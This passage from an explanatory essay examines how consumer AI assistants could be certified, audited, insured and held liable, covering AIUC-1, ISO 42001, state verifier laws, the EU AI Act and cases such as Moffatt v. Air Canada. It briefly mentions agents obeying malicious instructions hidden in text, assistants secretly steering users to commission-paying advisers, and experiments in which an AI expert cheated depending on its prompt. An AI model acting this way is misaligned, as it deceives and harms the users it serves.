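| App privacy label | The developer | Usually nothing, because nobody checks | App store |

Four labels are too few to prove which features matter, but there is some separate evidence on each feature. Over 85% of the hygiene inspections in Los Angeles were routine visits at random times, so a restaurant couldn't clean up just for the inspector. An inspector of AI assistants could get the same advantage by subscribing under an ordinary name and asking ordinary questions.

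Measurable criteria leave less room for favoritism, but sellers will tailor their work to whatever is measured. In an article by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), Leslie, who co-wrote the hygiene study, warned that health maintenance organizations might adapt to grading criteria even if these weren't ideal, and noted that patients want different things from such organizations. A grade for tax assistants would have to count missed deductions as well as false ones, or it would reward excessive caution.

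A grade also has to be able to fall. The eBay sellers who improved were those who had lost a status they could regain, whereas TRUSTe members had little reason to fear losing their seal. A fixed grade would be especially misleading for an AI assistant, because the operator may have switched models since the inspection.

Mandatory display may matter less than one might expect. In Los Angeles County cities that let restaurants choose whether to display their grade card, hygiene scores improved almost as much as in cities that required it. Customers may assume the worst when they see no card, so that even a restaurant with a B prefers to show it, or owners may have expected display to become compulsory soon. These restaurants had all been inspected, however. When Apple required privacy labels without inspection, more apps had labels, but there were also more doubtful claims that apps collected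 no data.

People mostly choose using the information in front of them. Fewer than 1% of eBay's buyers looked at the detailed ratings on sellers' profile pages, but the badge appeared in their search results. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that adding hygiene scores to restaurants' pages on the review site Yelp reduced customers' intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A warning on the worst restaurants' pages reduced intention to buy by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second warning. For the translator, the equivalent is the subscription page, which she sees before she has paid or uploaded any invoices.

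## Certification, insurance and liability for AI assistants

By late 2026, companies could buy several kinds of certificate for their AI products, and lawmakers had planned more. Most involve inspecting either a company's procedures or the developer of a large model. The few certificates for finished assistants are mainly for business customers, so the translator probably wouldn't find one on her tax assistant's subscription page.

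| Scheme | What it inspects | Who pays | Who chooses the inspector | When it repeats | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's procedures for managing AI | The company | The company | Every year | No certificate, or loss of it |
| AIUC-1 | One AI agent and its safeguards | The company | The company picks the auditor, but AIUC runs the tests | Tests every quarter, audit every year | No certificate, or loss of it |
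| Illinois audit law | Whether a large developer follows its own safety plan | The developer | The developer | Every year from 2028 | A public summary and possible fines |
| California verifier law | Controls needed to comply with state law | Usually the company | The company | No fixed schedule | Nothing automatic |
| EU AI Act, most high-risk uses | The AI system and its documentation | The company | Nobody, because the company assesses itself | After a substantial change | The company may not sell the system |
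| ChatGPT app directory | An app and the descriptions of its tools | OpenAI | OpenAI | When the descriptions change | Rejection or removal |

### Certificates for companies and for agents

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organization manages AI. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, an accredited certification body first reviews the company's documents, then checks whether its procedures work in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with annual checks. Accredited certifiers are themselves inspected. In Britain, UKAS does this inspection and has been developing accreditation for the standard.

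The tax company could meet such a standard by recording its assistant's risks, putting someone in charge of complaints and reviewing both on schedule. The assistant might still miss deductions. Good procedures probably make mistakes less common, but the translator can't tell by how much.

AIUC-1 comes closer to what she needs because it tests a particular AI agent, an assistant that can also take actions such as filing a return. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in 2025. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps in the client's safeguards and helps to close them. It then tests whether the agent invents facts, leaks data, misuses its tools or obeys malicious instructions hidden in the text it reads. Finally, an outside auditor examines the evidence. Schellman was the first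 firm authorized to do this, and BSI, the British standards body, offers a competing *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out several weaknesses in AIUC-1. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the client decides which product, tools and data the certificate covers. The client also chooses the auditor. AIUC wrote the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies paid by the issuers they rate.

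AIUC's founders argue that their insurance business makes them strict, because they would have to pay for losses caused by an agent they had wrongly certified. In Fortune (2025), co-founder Rune Kvist compared AIUC's role to car crash testing, which independent bodies do instead of Toyota. The argument is good for crashes and fires, which lead to claims, but weaker for harm that nobody notices.

Suppose AIUC earns $30,000 a year in fees and premiums from an operator whose bad advice costs its users $1 million a year. If 5% of those losses lead to claims, AIUC pays out $50,000 and does better to turn the operator away. If only 1% do, it pays out $10,000 and gains $20,000 by certifying the operator. Its insurance therefore gives it a strong reason to look for data leaks, which are more likely to lead to claims, and much less reason to look for missed deductions. Schellman also lists no test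 for paid recommendations.

Certified companies can show an AIUC-1 trustmark in a public registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which model version and tools the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. A company buying software for 500 employees might make these checks, but someone paying $15 a month probably won't.

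### Government plans for auditors

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) chose to begin by certifying individual AI assurance professionals, leaving certification of their methods and accreditation of their firms for later, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, reports that Britain has a larger AI assurance market, relative to its economy, than the US, Germany or France, but too few skilled people. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads the work on certifying individuals, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. The trade association techUK leads the industry advisory group.

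Certifying people helps with competence more than with independence. Gujarat's auditors were qualified, yet many reported false readings when the factories they audited chose and paid them.

Illinois has the first US law that requires outside audits of AI developers. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) says that from January 2028, large developers of the most advanced models must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether the developer follows its own published plans for managing catastrophic risks. The law applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. It therefore doesn't cover the tax company, and the audits have little to do with tax advice.

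The developer may also remove trade secrets and material that could endanger security before publishing the report, and DLA Piper found no provision that explicitly gives a state body the right to the unedited version.

DLA Piper adds that the published version must describe what kind of material the developer removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. Readers still can't check whether the missing parts would change their view of the developer.

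Several states are considering independent verification organizations, private bodies that a government approves to inspect AI systems. California passed a law on them in September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for approving verifiers and the procedures for suspending them. A verifier may take payment from the company it inspects, but the payment may not depend on the result. The 2008 agreement on upfront fees for credit ratings was similar, and under both arrangements a company can hire someone more lenient next time.

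This law doesn't require companies to hire a verifier. A companion law, summarized in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell audits of whether a company's controls comply with state law. People can report an auditor's misconduct to the state, which can remove the auditor from the registry. An accountant who graded the tax assistant's answers for accuracy would probably be doing a different kind of audit.

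An earlier draft of the California law, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. The legislature dropped that provision, and under the final law an audit is relevant evidence but not conclusive. The presumption would have made certificates much more valuable and encouraged more companies to seek them. It would also have encouraged companies to look for the most lenient verifier, since a careless company would gain the most from legal protection.

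The software industry group BSA welcomed other late changes, including the removal of minimum standards set by the state, but still called the verifier scheme premature. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step toward a system with more required audits.

Other states are further behind. Virginia has ordered a study of the idea, according to Fathom (2026), an organization that promotes it. A Minnesota bill to license verifiers was in committee in April (FastDemocracy, *HF 4544*, 2026). The April version of a Connecticut bill proposed a trial with up to five verifiers (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). DLA Piper also describes a draft federal bill under which large developers would hire government-licensed verifiers.

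### Loyalty pledges

The schemes described so far would reveal little about whether an assistant puts its user ahead of a sponsor. Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organization, is exploring a "Loyal Agent" mark with the GliaNet Alliance, which asks companies to pledge to act as fiduciaries. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, has a legal duty to put another person's interests first.

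Participants at a workshop described in Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* disagreed about what loyalty should require of an assistant. It might only have to avoid harming users, which is close to a duty of care, or it might have to actively advance their interests. If the tax assistant sent the translator to a competent accountant who paid it a commission and charged $200 more than an equally good one, the assistant might satisfy the first duty but not the second.

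The participants also discussed who could certify loyal agents. It might be Consumer Reports, a new professional association, or a movement like B Corp, which certifies companies for their social and environmental conduct. The certification mark existed only as a mock-up at the time. Consumer Reports has an advantage as an inspector because it already buys the products it tests as an ordinary customer would. If operators paid for the mark, however, Consumer Reports would face the same conflict of interest as other certifiers.

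A pledge not to take commissions doesn't by itself help users notice a breach. But an operator that signs one and then secretly takes commissions has made a false public statement, and the US Federal Trade Commission can act against such statements, as it did against TRUSTe. A broken pledge is easier to prove than bad advice, because an investigator needs only the pledge and the referral contract.

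A legal duty would also bind operators that hadn't agreed to it. The law professor Jack Balkin proposed in 2016 that online companies holding people's data should be "information fiduciaries". Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company that earns its money from targeted advertising can't easily serve both its users and its shareholders. Their objection is weaker for an operator funded by subscriptions, at least until it starts earning referral fees.

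### Screening by app stores

An app store can remove apps, and it chooses its own reviewers, so a seller can't look for a more lenient one in the same store. Since November 2025, Apple's rules have required apps to disclose when they share personal data with third-party AI and to get the user's permission first. OpenAI began accepting outside apps for ChatGPT in December 2025 and reviews each one before listing it.

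Under OpenAI's guidelines at the time, developers had to resubmit an approved app to change the names or descriptions of its tools. But the program behind a tool usually runs on the developer's own server, so the developer can change how it ranks accountants without changing the tool's description.

The official registry of MCP servers, launched as a preview in 2025, checks less. It confirms that a publisher controls the name its server appears under and leaves security checks to others. Confirming the name helps against impostors but wouldn't have caught the advertising that Pouryousef and colleagues found. The translator's assistant runs on a website, so no app store reviews it.

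### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sorts systems mainly by their use. An assistant that scores loan applicants, ranks job candidates or helps a court research the law is generally high-risk. Assistants that advise tenants about leases or freelancers about taxes aren't on the list of high-risk uses, although mistakes in tax advice can be expensive.

For most uses on that list, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) may do the assessment itself. It has to manage risks, test the system, keep technical records and allow for human oversight, and then declare that the system complies. An outside body may have to assess some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. AI in medical devices can also be high-risk, and in those cases the outside body that already checks the device also assesses the AI.

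Operators don't have to meet these duties yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI covers far more assistants and has applied since August 2026. It doesn't apply where the use of AI is obvious, as it would be to the translator. It doesn't require the operator to name the model, publish the system prompt or reveal commissions. Connecticut has a similar rule for AI companions, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* notes that the state exempts narrow, task-specific tools, which would probably include a tax assistant.

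The Act also makes developers of general-purpose models give technical information to the companies that build on them. The tax company might learn a good deal about its model this way, but it has no duty to pass that on to its subscribers.

### Certifying something that keeps changing

A certificate describes an assistant as it was when the inspector tested it. Suppose 10,000 users each ask the tax assistant 50 questions a month, and the operator switches to a worse model at a random moment. The new model answers an average of 750,000 questions before the next test if tests are quarterly, and three million if they are yearly.

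Inspecting the assistant again after every change would be safer but expensive. At $20,000 per inspection, an operator that revised its prompt every week would spend about $1.04 million a year, compared with its margin of $1.53 million on 10,000 subscriptions. The operator might revise the prompt less often as a result, which could leave known mistakes uncorrected.

The AI Act requires a new assessment only after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. Providers can describe some future changes in advance so that they don't trigger a new assessment. The rule makes sense for minor edits, but it relies on the provider to recognize which changes matter. In Erlei's experiments, a single sentence in the prompt stating the AI expert's objective determined whether it cheated.

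A cheaper approach would be to rerun an automatic test after each change and use the accountants only when the results get worse. If the assistant normally gets 95% of answers right, a test of 400 questions has about an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 92%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The certifier would have to keep replacing the questions so that the operator couldn't prepare for them. It would also need to know when the assistant had changed, which it could learn through attestation.

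Companies other than the operator can also cause the change. A model developer may retire the certified version, or the company behind a connected tool may start inserting advertisements. If the certificate names the model version, a business customer can at least notice when that version has been replaced.

### Who answers for a bad answer

In the student experiments, liability protected buyers more than verifiability did, but the experimenters enforced it automatically. Outside the laboratory, a user has to notice the harm, identify who caused it and decide that it is worth suing over.

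In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot had told a passenger that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. He learned this was wrong when the airline refused to pay. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. The award was only about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees, which would hardly have justified a full lawsuit, but the tribunal was set up to handle small claims cheaply online.

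By the same reasoning, the tax company would be liable for its assistant even if OpenAI or Anthropic had trained the model. The translator's contract is also with the tax company. But if she never claimed a deduction, nobody would reject it, so she might never learn that she had a case.

It is less clear whether she could also sue the model developer. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and soon realized that the claim was false. A company that sells an assistant specifically for taxes may find it harder to argue that users shouldn't rely on its answers.

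That same month, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue the chatbot company Character Technologies over her son's suicide. The judge also let her claims against Google proceed, partly on the theory that the company had supplied a component of the product. If courts accepted that theory more widely, developers would have a stronger reason to check their operators. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether Google was liable.

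### Insurers and operators too small to sue

A small operator may not have enough money to compensate its users, so their right to sue is worth little unless the operator is insured. Until recently, ordinary business policies often covered harm from AI because they didn't mention it. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how insurers are ending this "silent AI" coverage. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policies, introduced an optional exclusion that removes general liability coverage for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation "arising out of" generative AI.

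Such policies don't normally cover purely financial losses from bad advice, so the tax company would need professional liability insurance in any case. *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026) reports that brokers are urging businesses to check whether their policies still cover AI risks. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risks to insurers, warns that many companies have lost coverage without knowing it. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026), the head of the insurance broker Marsh says that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion". Both have services to sell to worried companies, but the new exclusion is a matter of record.

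Insurers have good reason to be wary because, as Lyons points out, one fault in an AI system can produce thousands of identical claims. If an accountant gives 100 clients the same wrong advice about laptops and each pays a $300 penalty, the loss is $30,000. If the tax assistant gives 10,000 users that advice and the tax authority audits one in a hundred, the loss is also $30,000. But if the authority learns of the error and checks every user's return, the loss is $3 million. An insurer with little experience can't easily estimate how likely the larger loss is.

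Other insurers see an opportunity. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes specialist insurers and startups moving into the gap. Trout has since joined AIUC but finished the research first. In November 2026 the insurer Cowbell introduced a separate policy on AI agent liability for small and medium-sized companies (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*).

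The operators least able to cover a large loss may also have the least reason to insure against it, because they can't lose more than they own. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Suppose the tax company has only $200,000 and faces a 10% chance of the $3 million loss. A $50,000 review of its advice would remove that risk, saving users $300,000 on average. But the review would save the company only $20,000 on average, so the company skips it. If the law required the company to insure the full $3 million, an insurer that could verify the review would charge about $300,000 less for an operator that had done it, which would give the company a good reason to pay for the review.

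Compulsory insurance works only if someone can enforce it, which is difficult if the operator is in another country or disappears. The EU's new product liability rules offer a partial solution. They treat software as a product and apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can claim from its importer or EU representative, and in some cases from an online marketplace. But the rules cover only injury, damaged property and lost data, not a purely financial loss such as a missed tax deduction.
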